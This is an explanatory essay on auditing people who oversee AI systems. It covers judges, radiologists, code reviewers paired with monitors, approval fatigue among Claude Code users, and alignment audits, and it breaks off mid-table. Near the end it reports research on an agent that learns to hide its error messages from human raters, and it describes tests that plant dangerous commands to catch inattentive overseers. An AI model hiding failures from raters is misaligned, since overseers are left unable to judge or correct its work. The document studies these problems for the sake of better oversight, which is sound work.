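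The share of judges who fail also depends on how the outcome is defined. Rambachan and Ludwig found that at least 64% failed when missing court or being arrested again counted as a single outcome, and at least 20% failed when missed court dates, violent crime and other crime were separate outcomes. Some judges who seem to misjudge "misconduct" may therefore just care about some kinds more than others.

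The judges who failed tended to underreact to risk, acting as if the safest and riskiest defendants differed less than they did. For each of these judges, the largest contradiction involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. When the test covered only the middle of the range, all the judges passed. Rambachan and Ludwig also calculated the smallest share of a judge's decisions that would have to be set aside for the rest to make sense. Among judges who failed without the correction, and with race and age allowed to affect preferences, the median share was 31%.

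This pattern suggests replacing judges only where they make mistakes. Rambachan compared two policies for the judges who failed. One let an algorithm decide every case. The other let it decide only cases in the top and bottom fifths of predicted risk and left the rest to the judge. He scored both by a weighted average of missed court dates and unnecessary detentions.

In Rambachan's 2022 working paper, the limited policy did at least as well as the judges for every weighting he tried, and up to 20% better for some. Letting the algorithm decide every case did better than the judges for most weightings but up to 25% worse for others. It did no better, or did worse, when an unnecessary detention counted between 0.3 and 0.8 times as much as a missed court date. Rambachan suggests that under those weightings the judges' priorities were close to the policymaker's, and that they had useful private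 information about the middle cases. In the published abstract, he likewise concludes that replacing judges where they make mistakes "dominates the status quo".

These percentages compare the lowest plausible score for each policy. The lowest scores for the algorithm and the judges may rest on different assumptions about detained defendants, so the comparison doesn't prove that the limited policy is better under every assumption. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform. Still, the results are a good reason to look for the particular cases an overseer gets wrong before removing the overseer altogether.

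### Low skill can look like caution

A reviewer who rejects many changes may seem especially worried about faults. She may instead be worse at finding them.

Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned changes, of which 100 are faulty. Both consider a missed fault ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, so both should reject any change that is more than 9% likely to be faulty. The skilled reviewer notices a warning sign in 90% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones. The less skilled reviewer notices one in 80% of faulty changes and 40% of sound ones.

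| | Skilled reviewer | Less skilled reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a warning sign | 180 | 440 |
| Share of those that are faulty | 50% | 18% |
| Share of the others that are faulty | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Best policy | Reject if there is a sign | Reject if there is a sign |
| Faults missed | 10 | 20 |

The less skilled reviewer rejects more than twice as many changes as her colleague and misses twice as many faults. An auditor who assumed that both had the same information would conclude from the rejections that she cares more about missed faults. But if they did have the same information, caring more about faults would not make her miss more of them.

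*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) studied this problem among radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. An earlier abstract, for Chan's talk *Selection with Skills*, reports that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had higher rates of missed cases among the patients they cleared. In the researchers' model, radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones sensibly diagnose pneumonia on weaker evidence. The researchers estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates. SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where two of them are senior fellows, reports that skill accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

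The distinction affects what a manager should do. If the less skilled reviewer were only overcautious, telling her to reject fewer changes might help. But she can't tell which of her 440 suspicious changes are the worst. If she were told to reject only 180, as her colleague does, she would have to choose them more or less at random, and she would miss about 67 faults instead of 20. Training her to recognise better warning signs would help much more. Chan and colleagues likewise find that policies that improve skill do better than uniform guidelines.

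Her decisions aren't mistakes in Rambachan's sense, because she does the best she can with what she notices. His upper bounds on missing outcomes remain valid when reviewers differ in skill, because the bounds rely on random assignment and don't require the strict reviewer to reject everything the lenient one rejects. Chan and colleagues warn that other methods based on random assignment can be highly misleading if they ignore differences in skill.

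### Measuring preferences separately

An auditor cannot always avoid an exclusion restriction by choosing the simplest explanation of the reviewer's behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, shows why. It describes behaviour as the product of a reward, which represents what someone wants, and a planner, which represents how they turn wants into actions. Many different pairs of reward and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

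The reviewer who approves risky type A changes and rejects safer type B ones may want to prevent faults but misjudge type A. She may instead judge every risk correctly and just like approving type A changes. Or she may want the opposite of what her decisions achieve and reliably choose the wrong action. All three explanations fit the log equally well. An account in which she always wants exactly what she does is simpler than the first explanation, which is the sensible one, because it needs little more than a description of her decisions, while a realistic account of someone's values and biases is complicated.

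Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs assumptions that don't come from behaviour alone. Rambachan's model, for example, assumes that the reviewer never prefers an error to a correct decision, and that some features don't affect her preferences. These assumptions are fairly modest for code review, but no number of logged decisions could establish them.

Decisions can still reveal preferences when the auditor knows what the person believed. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which the auditor can calculate the chance of each state from everything the person saw. An optimal reviewer rejects changes whose chance of a fault is above some threshold and accepts those below it. The auditor can infer from this threshold how bad the reviewer considers accepting a faulty change relative to rejecting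 a sound one.

Obvious cases don't help the analyst estimate a reviewer's cost ratio, because nearly any reviewer will reject a change that is certain to delete customer data and accept one that is certain only to correct a spelling mistake. Only uncertain changes distinguish a reviewer who would accept a 10% risk from one who wouldn't. Laidlaw and Russell show that the number of decisions the analyst needs is proportional to 1/(pε), where ε is the desired precision and p is the density of cases near the reviewer's threshold. If half as many cases fall near the threshold, the analyst needs twice as many decisions.

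Analysts can also allow for some kinds of mistake. If a reviewer always ignores test results but otherwise decides as well as possible, an analyst who knows this can still recover her cost ratio. Under further conditions, the analyst can recover it without knowing in advance which features she ignores. If her mistakes could take any form, the analyst generally can't infer her preferences from her decisions.

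The method as it stands is unsuited to an ordinary decision log, because it doesn't account for the reviewer's private information. But a team could use the idea in a separate exercise, by giving the reviewer short descriptions of invented type A and type B changes, stating the chance that each is faulty, and asking whether she would accept it. Because the changes are invented, she would have no private information about them.

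If she switches from accepting to rejecting at about 25% for both types, the exclusion restriction looks reasonable, and her real decisions probably reflect a mistake. If she switches at 33% for type A and 17% for type B, different preferences can explain her real decisions. The answers would only be a guide, because a reviewer may be more careful when a real payment system is at stake, and Laidlaw and Russell note that people may respond differently to described risks and risks they know from experience.

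### Informed and mistaken at once

A reviewer who makes a mistake may still have private information. Suppose the monitor can tell only which type a change is, and the reviewer checks 200 changes of each type, with the following results.

| Type | Decision | Changes | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accept | 100 | 30 |
| A | Reject | 100 | 60 |
| B | Accept | 100 | 5 |
| B | Reject | 100 | 20 |

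Within each type, the changes she rejects are much more likely to be faulty than those she accepts. She clearly notices something that the monitor doesn't, and ExpertTest would probably detect it, since it compares changes that look the same on record. Rambachan's test, which compares changes that look different, would show that 30% of the type A changes she accepts are faulty, compared with only 20% of the type B changes she rejects.

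Both results can be correct. She is good at telling better changes from worse ones within each type, but she doesn't account enough for type A changes being faulty more often (45%, compared with 12.5% for type B). She may be judging each change against others of its type. A reviewer can easily be good at spotting a problem in a particular change without knowing how often such changes fail. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied likewise had useful information that the AI lacked, but combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

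Suppose a missed fault counts as a loss of 5 and a wrong rejection as a loss of 1. Her decisions give a total loss of 295, from 35 missed faults and 120 wrong rejections. A rule that ignores her, rejecting all type A changes and accepting all type B ones, gives a loss of only 235. The best policy is to reject all type A changes and follow her decisions on type B, which gives a loss of 215. An auditor who compared only the first two totals might miss this policy and recommend removing her.

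The team should therefore stop letting her approve type A changes on her own and keep using her judgment on type B. It could also tell her the fault rate for each type. If she then became stricter with type A and more lenient with type B, while still picking out the worst changes of each, she might do better than any rule based on her old decisions.

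## From added information to a claim of complementarity

A team can't predict how well a reviewer will do with the monitor just from a good estimate of what her information could add. The reviewer with three impressions is correct on 75% of changes on her own, and the monitor is correct on 70%. The best use of her impression and the flag would be correct on 81%, as calculated earlier, but she may score only 74% when she uses the monitor.

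Suppose she follows the flag whenever her impression is middling, as she should. In 250 of the 1,000 changes, the monitor's output conflicts with a clear impression: 125 look low-risk to her but have a flag, and 125 look high-risk but have none. She should trust herself on all of these, but she follows the monitor on 159, which lowers her chance of being right on each from 72% to 28%. As a result, she makes about 70 fewer correct decisions, 740 instead of 810.

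The reviewer and the monitor therefore have a *potential* gain of 6 percentage points over the better of the two alone, and a *realised* gain of −1 point. An auditor can estimate the potential gain from the reviewer's unaided decisions, the monitor's output and the outcomes. To measure the realised gain, the auditor also has to observe the reviewer using the monitor.

### What experiments have found

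*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, found a similar shortfall. It pooled 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the human and the AI did better alone. For tasks that involved choosing between options, as code review does, the shortfall was 0.27.

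The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI performed better alone. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. When the human was better, the combination beat the human by 0.46. In one experiment, people classified about 55% of hotel reviews correctly, the AI about 73%, and the two together about 69%. With the same interface and an AI as accurate as the one used for hotel reviews, people identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI.

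Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler reason may be that the human had the final say in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who keeps most of her own answers and takes some good advice will usually finish a little above where she started, so she beats the AI only if she started close to it or ahead of it. The code reviewer, at 75% against the monitor's 70%, is ahead for now, but a better monitor could leave her too far behind for a small improvement to close the gap.

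Later evidence on generative AI is no more encouraging. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone, but 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause.

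The agents could have missed studies or misread results, and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. The review also included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the AI models were probably well behind current ones. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether there was complementarity.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In Amin and colleagues' terms, the monitor's flag has a value of 0.06 beyond what the reviewer already knows, and the penalty for her misuse of it is 0.07, so her realised gain is −0.01. For squared error and similar losses, they prove that the penalty equals the average distance between the person's report and the one an ideal reasoner would give with the same information. A more informative AI may raise both the value and the penalty, because people can also misuse it more badly.

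Amin and colleagues focus on one kind of misuse, *correlation neglect*, in which a person treats the AI's report as independent of her own information even though both draw on the same evidence. Suppose half of all changes are faulty, and a certain test fails four times as often for faulty changes as for sound ones. The test fails, so the monitor reports an 80% chance of a fault. The reviewer has also seen the failure, and she has read the code. It looks clean, which is six times as common among sound changes as among faulty ones.

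The failed test puts the odds of a fault at 4 to 1, and her reading brings them down to 4 to 6, or 40%. She should accept the change. The monitor's report adds nothing, because it comes entirely from a test result she has already counted. If she treats it as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again, gets 16 to 6, or 73%, and rejects a change she would have been right to accept without the monitor.

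Agarwal and colleagues looked for this mistake in their radiology experiment. They described how each radiologist combined the two sources of information as follows:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's report)

The strength of a report is how many times more likely the AI is to give it when the condition is present than when it is absent. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and calculates the strength given what she already knows, so she counts shared evidence only once. In the model that best fit the radiologists, d was close to 1, b was smaller, and the strength was not adjusted for shared evidence. This matches the underweighting and double counting described earlier.

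Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight can't make a person's decisions worse if she accounts correctly for shared evidence, because she moves in the right direction but stops short. But counting evidence twice can make decisions worse, even for someone who also underweights the AI. In the code example, a reviewer with b = 0.5 would multiply the odds by 2 instead of 4, arrive at 8 to 6, or 57%, and still reject.

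The radiologists did use the AI. Seeing its prediction reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Their accuracy stayed flat because the gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It reduced accuracy when its own prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist was already confident, usually correctly, that the patient didn't have the condition.

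The researchers had 33 of the radiologists read each case four times, at least two weeks apart, to observe the same person judging the same case with and without help. Seeing the AI's prediction in one session did not pull their estimates towards it in later ones, so the gap seems to have been long enough. A code review team could do the same with a sample of old changes. One weakness is that, as in Alur and colleagues' X-ray study, accuracy was measured against the opinion of five radiologists who had read the same images.

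### How overlap changes the result

Amin and colleagues also calculate how much evidence the human and the AI must share for assistance to do harm. In their model, the state is a number, and the human and the AI each have some equally reliable clues about it. *Overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The human knows how good the AI is but treats all its clues as new.

The table applies their formulas to a human whose clues, taken together, are as informative as what everyone knew at the start. The AI's strength is the number of clues it has divided by the number the human has, so an AI with a strength of 2 has twice as many clues as the human.

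| Overlap | Human alone is best | Assisted human is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Strength below 2.56 | Strength above 2.56 |
| 60% | Strength below 0.40 | Strength from 0.40 to 1.21 | Strength above 1.21 |
| 85% | Strength below 1 | Never | Strength above 1 |

When overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it offers is new. Between 50% and an upper limit (75% here), a weak AI makes the human worse, a moderately strong one produces complementarity, and a very strong one does better alone. Above the upper limit, no AI produces complementarity, whatever its strength, and the team should use whichever of the two is better. The upper limit is higher for more expert humans.

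An ideal reasoner would never do worse than the AI alone, however large the overlap. In this model, double counting eventually makes the human a liability, so training or a better interface could keep her useful for longer. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. For a code monitor, this would mean learning from the faulty changes that reviewers accepted.

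The model is very stylised, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work. They argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, since a better AI draws more clues from the same pool. This may not hold in code review. A monitor that gains access to the team's chat history might learn things that reviewers already knew, such as the billing quirk.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

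Double counting is only one way to lose the potential gain. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* divides the loss into two parts without assuming any particular mistake. It defines *reliance* as how often a person follows the AI when it disagrees with her initial decision. The *reliance loss* is the payoff she loses by doing this too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss* is the payoff she loses by following the AI on the wrong cases, given how often she follows it.

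The monitor disagrees with the reviewer's unaided decision on 400 of the 1,000 changes. She should follow the monitor on the 150 where her impression was middling but not on the 250 where it was clear, so her ideal reliance is 37.5%. The table compares the reviewer from the start of this section with a colleague who has the same impressions and score.

| | Reviewer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the monitor when her impression is middling | 150 of 150 | 67 of 150 |
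| Follows the monitor against a clear impression | 159 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
| Reliance | 77% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Best possible accuracy at that level of reliance | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Reliance loss | 0.07 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 0.07 |

The reviewer should follow the monitor less. That advice would be useless to her colleague, who follows it exactly as often as she should but can't tell when. She needs help recognising the changes on which the monitor is more likely to be right. (The framework divides both losses by the potential gain, here 0.06, so that auditors can compare different tasks.)

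The auditor must know the reviewers' impressions to divide the loss this way. With only their initial decisions to accept or reject, the auditor would put the best possible accuracy at 0.755 and the loss at just 0.015.

The framework has been applied to three earlier experiments. In the one by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. They did better than either people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the potential gain. They followed the AI somewhat too often, but most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's hotel review task, the AI was so much better than people that even ideal use of both would have added very little to the AI alone. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller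 reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss.

These discrimination losses are probably too high, because unique questions cause the same overfitting in the main analysis as unique review comments would. A more cautious version of the analysis that groups similar cases reportedly leads to the same conclusions.

### When nobody has seen the two together

To work out when to follow the monitor, a team needs records of the reviewer's judgment, the monitor's output and the correct answer for the same changes. A team that has just installed a new monitor doesn't have these records. It may know how accurate the reviewer and the monitor each are alone, but that isn't enough.

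*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) studies fixed rules for combining calibrated probabilities from people and AI systems into a decision. It proves that a rule is sure to be at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party only if it always defers to the same party, except where another is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and trusting the most confident party can therefore all be less accurate than every party involved.

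This can happen with only 100 changes:

| Reviewer's probability of a fault | Monitor's probability of a fault | Changes | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 |
| 90% | 40% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 45 | 20 |

Both parties are calibrated, and each judges 75 changes correctly. When they disagree, averaging their estimates and trusting the more confident party both lead to a rejection. All 10 of those changes are sound, so either rule judges only 70 correctly. A team that had this table would reject a change only when both parties put the risk at 90%, and would judge 80 correctly.

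The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't imply that averaging usually does harm. Peng and colleagues point out that methods for combining predictions succeed when the predictions are independent or when there is data on how they relate. Their exception for certainty also suggests a workable arrangement, in which the reviewer overrules the monitor only when she is sure. This suits the reviewer who remembers the billing job, but it would fail with one who is equally sure of her hunches.

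*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* shows what a person would have to believe about an untested AI to be certain of gaining from it. She is estimating a number, such as how much damage a change would do. She knows how reliable her own estimates are and how they relate to the AI's, which is cheap to find out. She doesn't know how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. With h for her estimate, a for the AI's and ω for the true value, she can be sure of a gain from giving the AI some weight if and only if:

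γ < δ × Var(h | ω) / Var(h)

Here δ is the lowest covariance between a and ω that she considers possible, so it measures how informative the AI is at worst. γ is the highest possible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and the fraction is the share of the variation in her estimates that is error. If that share is 40% and δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.2. Any informative AI meets the condition if the errors are negatively correlated, but if they are positively correlated, the AI has to be more informative or she has to be less accurate.

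The paper compares human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963. When predicting the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.216. Prompting the model to reason against the consensus lowered these correlations to 0.498 and −0.338. The errors remained positively correlated under the other prompts tested.

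The figure of 0.963 probably exaggerates how similar people's and models' mistakes are. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who answer 50% to every yes-or-no question will have perfectly correlated errors because the outcomes are the same. The human forecasts in that comparison also had a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the result may not apply to competent forecasters. The social science figure looks more believable. There, the cautious combination reduced squared error by about 3% with the ordinary prompt and 6% with the contrarian one, compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

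### Dividing the cases instead

A team can also measure how people perform with the AI and assign cases accordingly, without working out what those people know. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, call this a "sufficient-statistic approach", but not in Blackwell's sense. Their statistic is a function, V(x), which gives the share of cases that people classify correctly when the AI reports a probability of x. It is sufficient because a designer who has it can choose the best policy without a model of how people think, not because it summarises anyone's information.

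If the AI is calibrated, following it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer compares this with V(x) and lets the AI decide wherever the AI does better. To predict the effect of untried policies, such as giving people only a rough risk level, the designer also has to assume that V(x) is the same under every policy. For example, people would have to do equally well when the AI rates a single case at 70% and when "70%" stands for a mixture of cases that it rates at 50% and 90%.

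The researchers estimated V(x) from 1,501 people, who each judged, with help from GPT-4o, whether 30 statements were true. When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, people were right 62% of the time, so they had information that its probability lacked. (They could search the web, and the AI couldn't.) When the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it. The researchers used V(x) to predict the accuracy of several policies.

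| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without it | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

A second experiment tested these policies, except the one that let the AI decide everything. All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results, and the two best policies were statistically indistinguishable. So people and the AI achieved complementarity, but almost all of it came from dividing the cases between them, and showing people the AI's probability added very little.

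Amin and colleagues object that the assumption about V(x) typically fails when the human's and the AI's information are still related after accounting for the truth, the situation they consider most important. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky agree, and give an extreme example in which a person has exactly the same information as the AI. If the AI reports 50% because its information favors neither answer, she can only guess and is right half the time. If "50%" stands for a mixture of cases in which the AI's information settles the answer one way or the other, she knows the answer in each case and is always right.

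In the study, the correlation between people's and the AI's assessments was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones, which may be why the predictions held up. The correlation could easily be higher in code review, where the reviewer and the monitor read the same code. A team using the method should therefore test the chosen policy, as the study did, before relying on it.

The researchers also used V(x) to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still give people a substantial share of the cases, but would hardly improve on letting the AI decide everything. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. If the new model can look up the same web pages as people do, its information will overlap more with theirs and the assumption will be less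 safe.

### The evidence each claim needs

Each claim about the reviewer and the monitor needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| She has information the monitor lacks | Her unaided decisions help to predict faults among changes that the monitor scores alike |
| Her information could improve the results | On new cases, the best use of her decisions and the monitor's output has a higher payoff than the best use of either alone |
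| The monitor helps her | Her payoff is higher on changes where the team randomly chose to show her the monitor |
| They achieve complementarity | Her payoff with the monitor is higher than both her unaided payoff and the monitor's |

The potential gain also supports the more limited claim that a program could merge her decisions with the monitor's output and do better than either alone. This doesn't require her to use the monitor well, but it does require her to keep deciding as she did before. Reviewers who know that a program will merge their reports may start to exaggerate them.

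To claim complementarity, the auditor should compare the assisted reviewer with the monitor at the best threshold for the team's payoff function. Otherwise the reviewer might win only because of a badly chosen threshold. If she beats the monitor at its best threshold, she must be using information that its score doesn't contain. The auditor also needs follow-up on a sample of the changes the reviewer rejected but the monitor would have accepted.

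Small differences in accuracy take a lot of data to detect. If the payoff is accuracy and the outcome of every change is known, a team would need about 750 changes reviewed with the monitor and 750 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 0.75 to 0.81. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 0.75 to 0.74, it would need about 30,000 of each. Few teams could collect that many before replacing the monitor. The comparison would then have to start again, because the new monitor's information may overlap differently with what the reviewer knows.

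## Auditing people who oversee AI systems

People who oversee general AI systems approve an agent's commands, review the code it writes, rate a chatbot's answers, or look inside a model for hidden flaws. An auditor can use the same benchmark and tests for all of these jobs, but the data are usually harder to work with than bail records or X-rays.

Overseers approve almost everything. If a reviewer rejects 3% of changes, at most 6% of ExpertTest's pairs can contain one rejection and one approval, and if the payoff is accuracy, her decisions may have no measurable value. True outcomes are also scarce or late, since a faulty change may run for months before it fails, and people may never find out whether a model has a hidden flaw. Much of what the overseer sees comes from the AI she is checking, such as its summary of a code change or the log of its commands, so her decisions depend on both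 what she knows and what the AI left out. The developer may also replace the model before the auditor has collected enough decisions.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic has published data on how people oversee its coding agent, Claude Code. In early 2026, the agent by default asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users could switch to automatic approval and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

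Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among fairly new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic thinks that experienced users moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. An auditor who looked only at approvals might conclude instead that these users had stopped checking.

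That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up before their 750th session. The data don't show whether the work was going wrong when users interrupted it, so they can't establish that users knew something the agent didn't.

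The reasons for interrupting also vary. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, which probably reflected knowledge the agent lacked. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, and in another 7% wanted to take the next step personally. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the AI being overseen was also judging why people had stopped it.

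The approval rate also depends on what the agent asks users to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans may be easier to understand, or users may have stronger preferences about them.

### Three reviewers with the same approval rate

A 97% approval rate could mean that a reviewer has informed trust in the AI, isn't paying attention, or finds interrupting burdensome. Suppose three reviewers each see the same 1,000 AI-written changes, of which 35 are faulty, and each approves 970.

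The informed reviewer reads every change and rejects 30 that look bad, 18 of which are faulty. She has no doubts about the rest, although they contain 17 faults she missed. The inattentive reviewer rejects 30 changes for reasons unrelated to faults, such as their titles, and about one of them is faulty.

The reluctant reviewer rejects the same 30 changes as the informed one. She also has doubts about another 70, of which 14 are faulty, but approves them because a rejection delays the release and starts an argument. Suppose she counts a missed fault as a loss of 10, a wrong rejection as a loss of 1, and the trouble of rejecting anything as a further loss of k. If p is the chance of a fault, she should reject when:

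10p > (1 − p) + k, or p > (1 + k)/11

If rejecting is no trouble, her threshold is 9%, and she should reject all 100 suspicious changes. If k is 4, the threshold is 45%. She then rejects the 30 bad-looking changes, which each have a 60% chance of being faulty, and lets through the 70 doubtful ones, which each have a 20% chance.

| | Informed | Inattentive | Reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes approved | 970 | 970 | 970 |
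| Faults among the 30 rejected | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Approved changes she doubted | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Faults among those | 0 | 0 | 14 |

An auditor who follows up on the rejected changes can identify the inattentive reviewer. But the informed and reluctant reviewers have identical logs, even though the reluctant one has useful doubts about 14 more faults.

Auditors can plant faults to detect inattention without waiting long for outcomes. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

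Inattention is the most likely explanation, because the danger was obvious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem in ordinary use and calls it "approval fatigue". But the testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, and might have been more careful at work. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, so tiredness may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the results in August 2026 to support replacing permission requests with an automatic classifier as the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so an independent replication would be useful.

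The testers also added little to that classifier. It missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier refused would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. These figures don't measure false alarms, because every planted command was dangerous. A team that plants faults should also record how often reviewers reject similar changes that have no faults.

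Planted faults wouldn't distinguish the informed reviewer from the reluctant one if both rejected only the obvious faults. To tell them apart, the auditor could return a random sample of approved changes to each reviewer when nobody is waiting for a release, and ask how likely each change is to contain a fault. Out of 200 approved changes, the reluctant reviewer would have doubts about roughly 14, and the informed reviewer would have none. Since a second look may produce new doubts, it would be better to let reviewers mark a change as "approved with doubts" during the original review.

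Time spent is weaker evidence. Nobody can read 400 lines of code in two seconds, but a long review may include a break, and an expert may recognise a routine change quickly. Time is more useful as a signal in its own right. If a reviewer spends longer on the approved changes that later turn out to be faulty, she may be noticing something her decisions don't reveal. The auditor can test this by using her reading time in place of her decisions.

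A reviewer may also pay attention but rely entirely on the AI's account of its work. To check this, the team can ask her to make her decisions on a random sample of changes before reading the agent's summary. If her decisions predict faults only when she has read the summary first, her apparent knowledge probably comes from it.

### When the AI controls what the overseer sees

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ratings can mislead if people see only part of what the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. If the log shows no error, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped an installation or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she will prefer the clean log to one with an error, and training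 on her preferences will teach the agent to hide errors.

An auditor who compared her ratings with the true outcomes might conclude that she can't recognise a failed installation. In fact she never saw the error. Lang and colleagues therefore model the rating as an average over everything she thinks may have happened:

value of log o to her = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s)

Here s is a possible sequence of events, B is the probability she gives s after seeing the log, and G is how good she would consider s if she knew it had happened.

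Even someone who knows B exactly may be unable to work out G. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The user thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 6. She may value both outcomes at 6, or she may value a success without suppressed errors at 10 and one with them at 2. Collecting more ratings of that log can't distinguish these possibilities.

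Lang and colleagues used a simulated rater to test the approach on four toy cases in which ordinary training led to the wrong action. Accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best action in three cases. One of those three results was luck, because the ratings were also consistent with values that favoured a different action.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, rather than as probabilities for every possible sequence of events, which people don't really assign. In an earlier experiment they discuss, people watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their approval should count in favour of grasping the ball, since they believed they were approving a grasp.

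In this model, a person's rating is the sum of the values she places on the features she believes are present. Suppose a reviewer gives 5 points to a change she believes fixes a bug, and −15 to one she believes fixes a bug but breaks the billing job. The fix is worth 5 to her and the broken job −20. If she gives 5 points to another change without realising that it breaks the billing job, the auditor can work out that she would have given it −15 had she known.

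This works only because she recognised the problem in at least one change. If she had never believed that a change broke the job, an auditor could not infer from her ratings how much she minded a broken job. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw.

The auditor still needs to know what the reviewer believed. Lang and Forré propose using large AI models to approximate people's beliefs, and prove that the approximation doesn't have to use exactly the same features as the person. They leave practical tests to future work. For code review, a simpler option is to ask the reviewer to write one line on what she thinks the change does. If she approves a change that breaks the billing job and writes "only tidies up the code", she has misunderstood the change. If she writes "breaks the nightly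 job, but nobody uses it", her payoff function may differ from the auditor's.

### An alignment audit without people

An alignment audit checks a model for hidden flaws, such as a harmful tendency learned in training. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues applied their measures to a small example. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test text, they had one of the two models, chosen at random, continue it. The task was to judge whether the chosen model had been trained on toxic comments, and judgments were scored by accuracy.

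The judge saw the text and its continuation, sometimes along with descriptions of between one and five features of the model's internal activity. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks this activity into patterns that people can often interpret. The information in the features increased up to three features and then levelled off. By that point, they provided about 96% of the value that an ideal judge could get from the whole case. The judge's actual gains were much smaller:

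| Features shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
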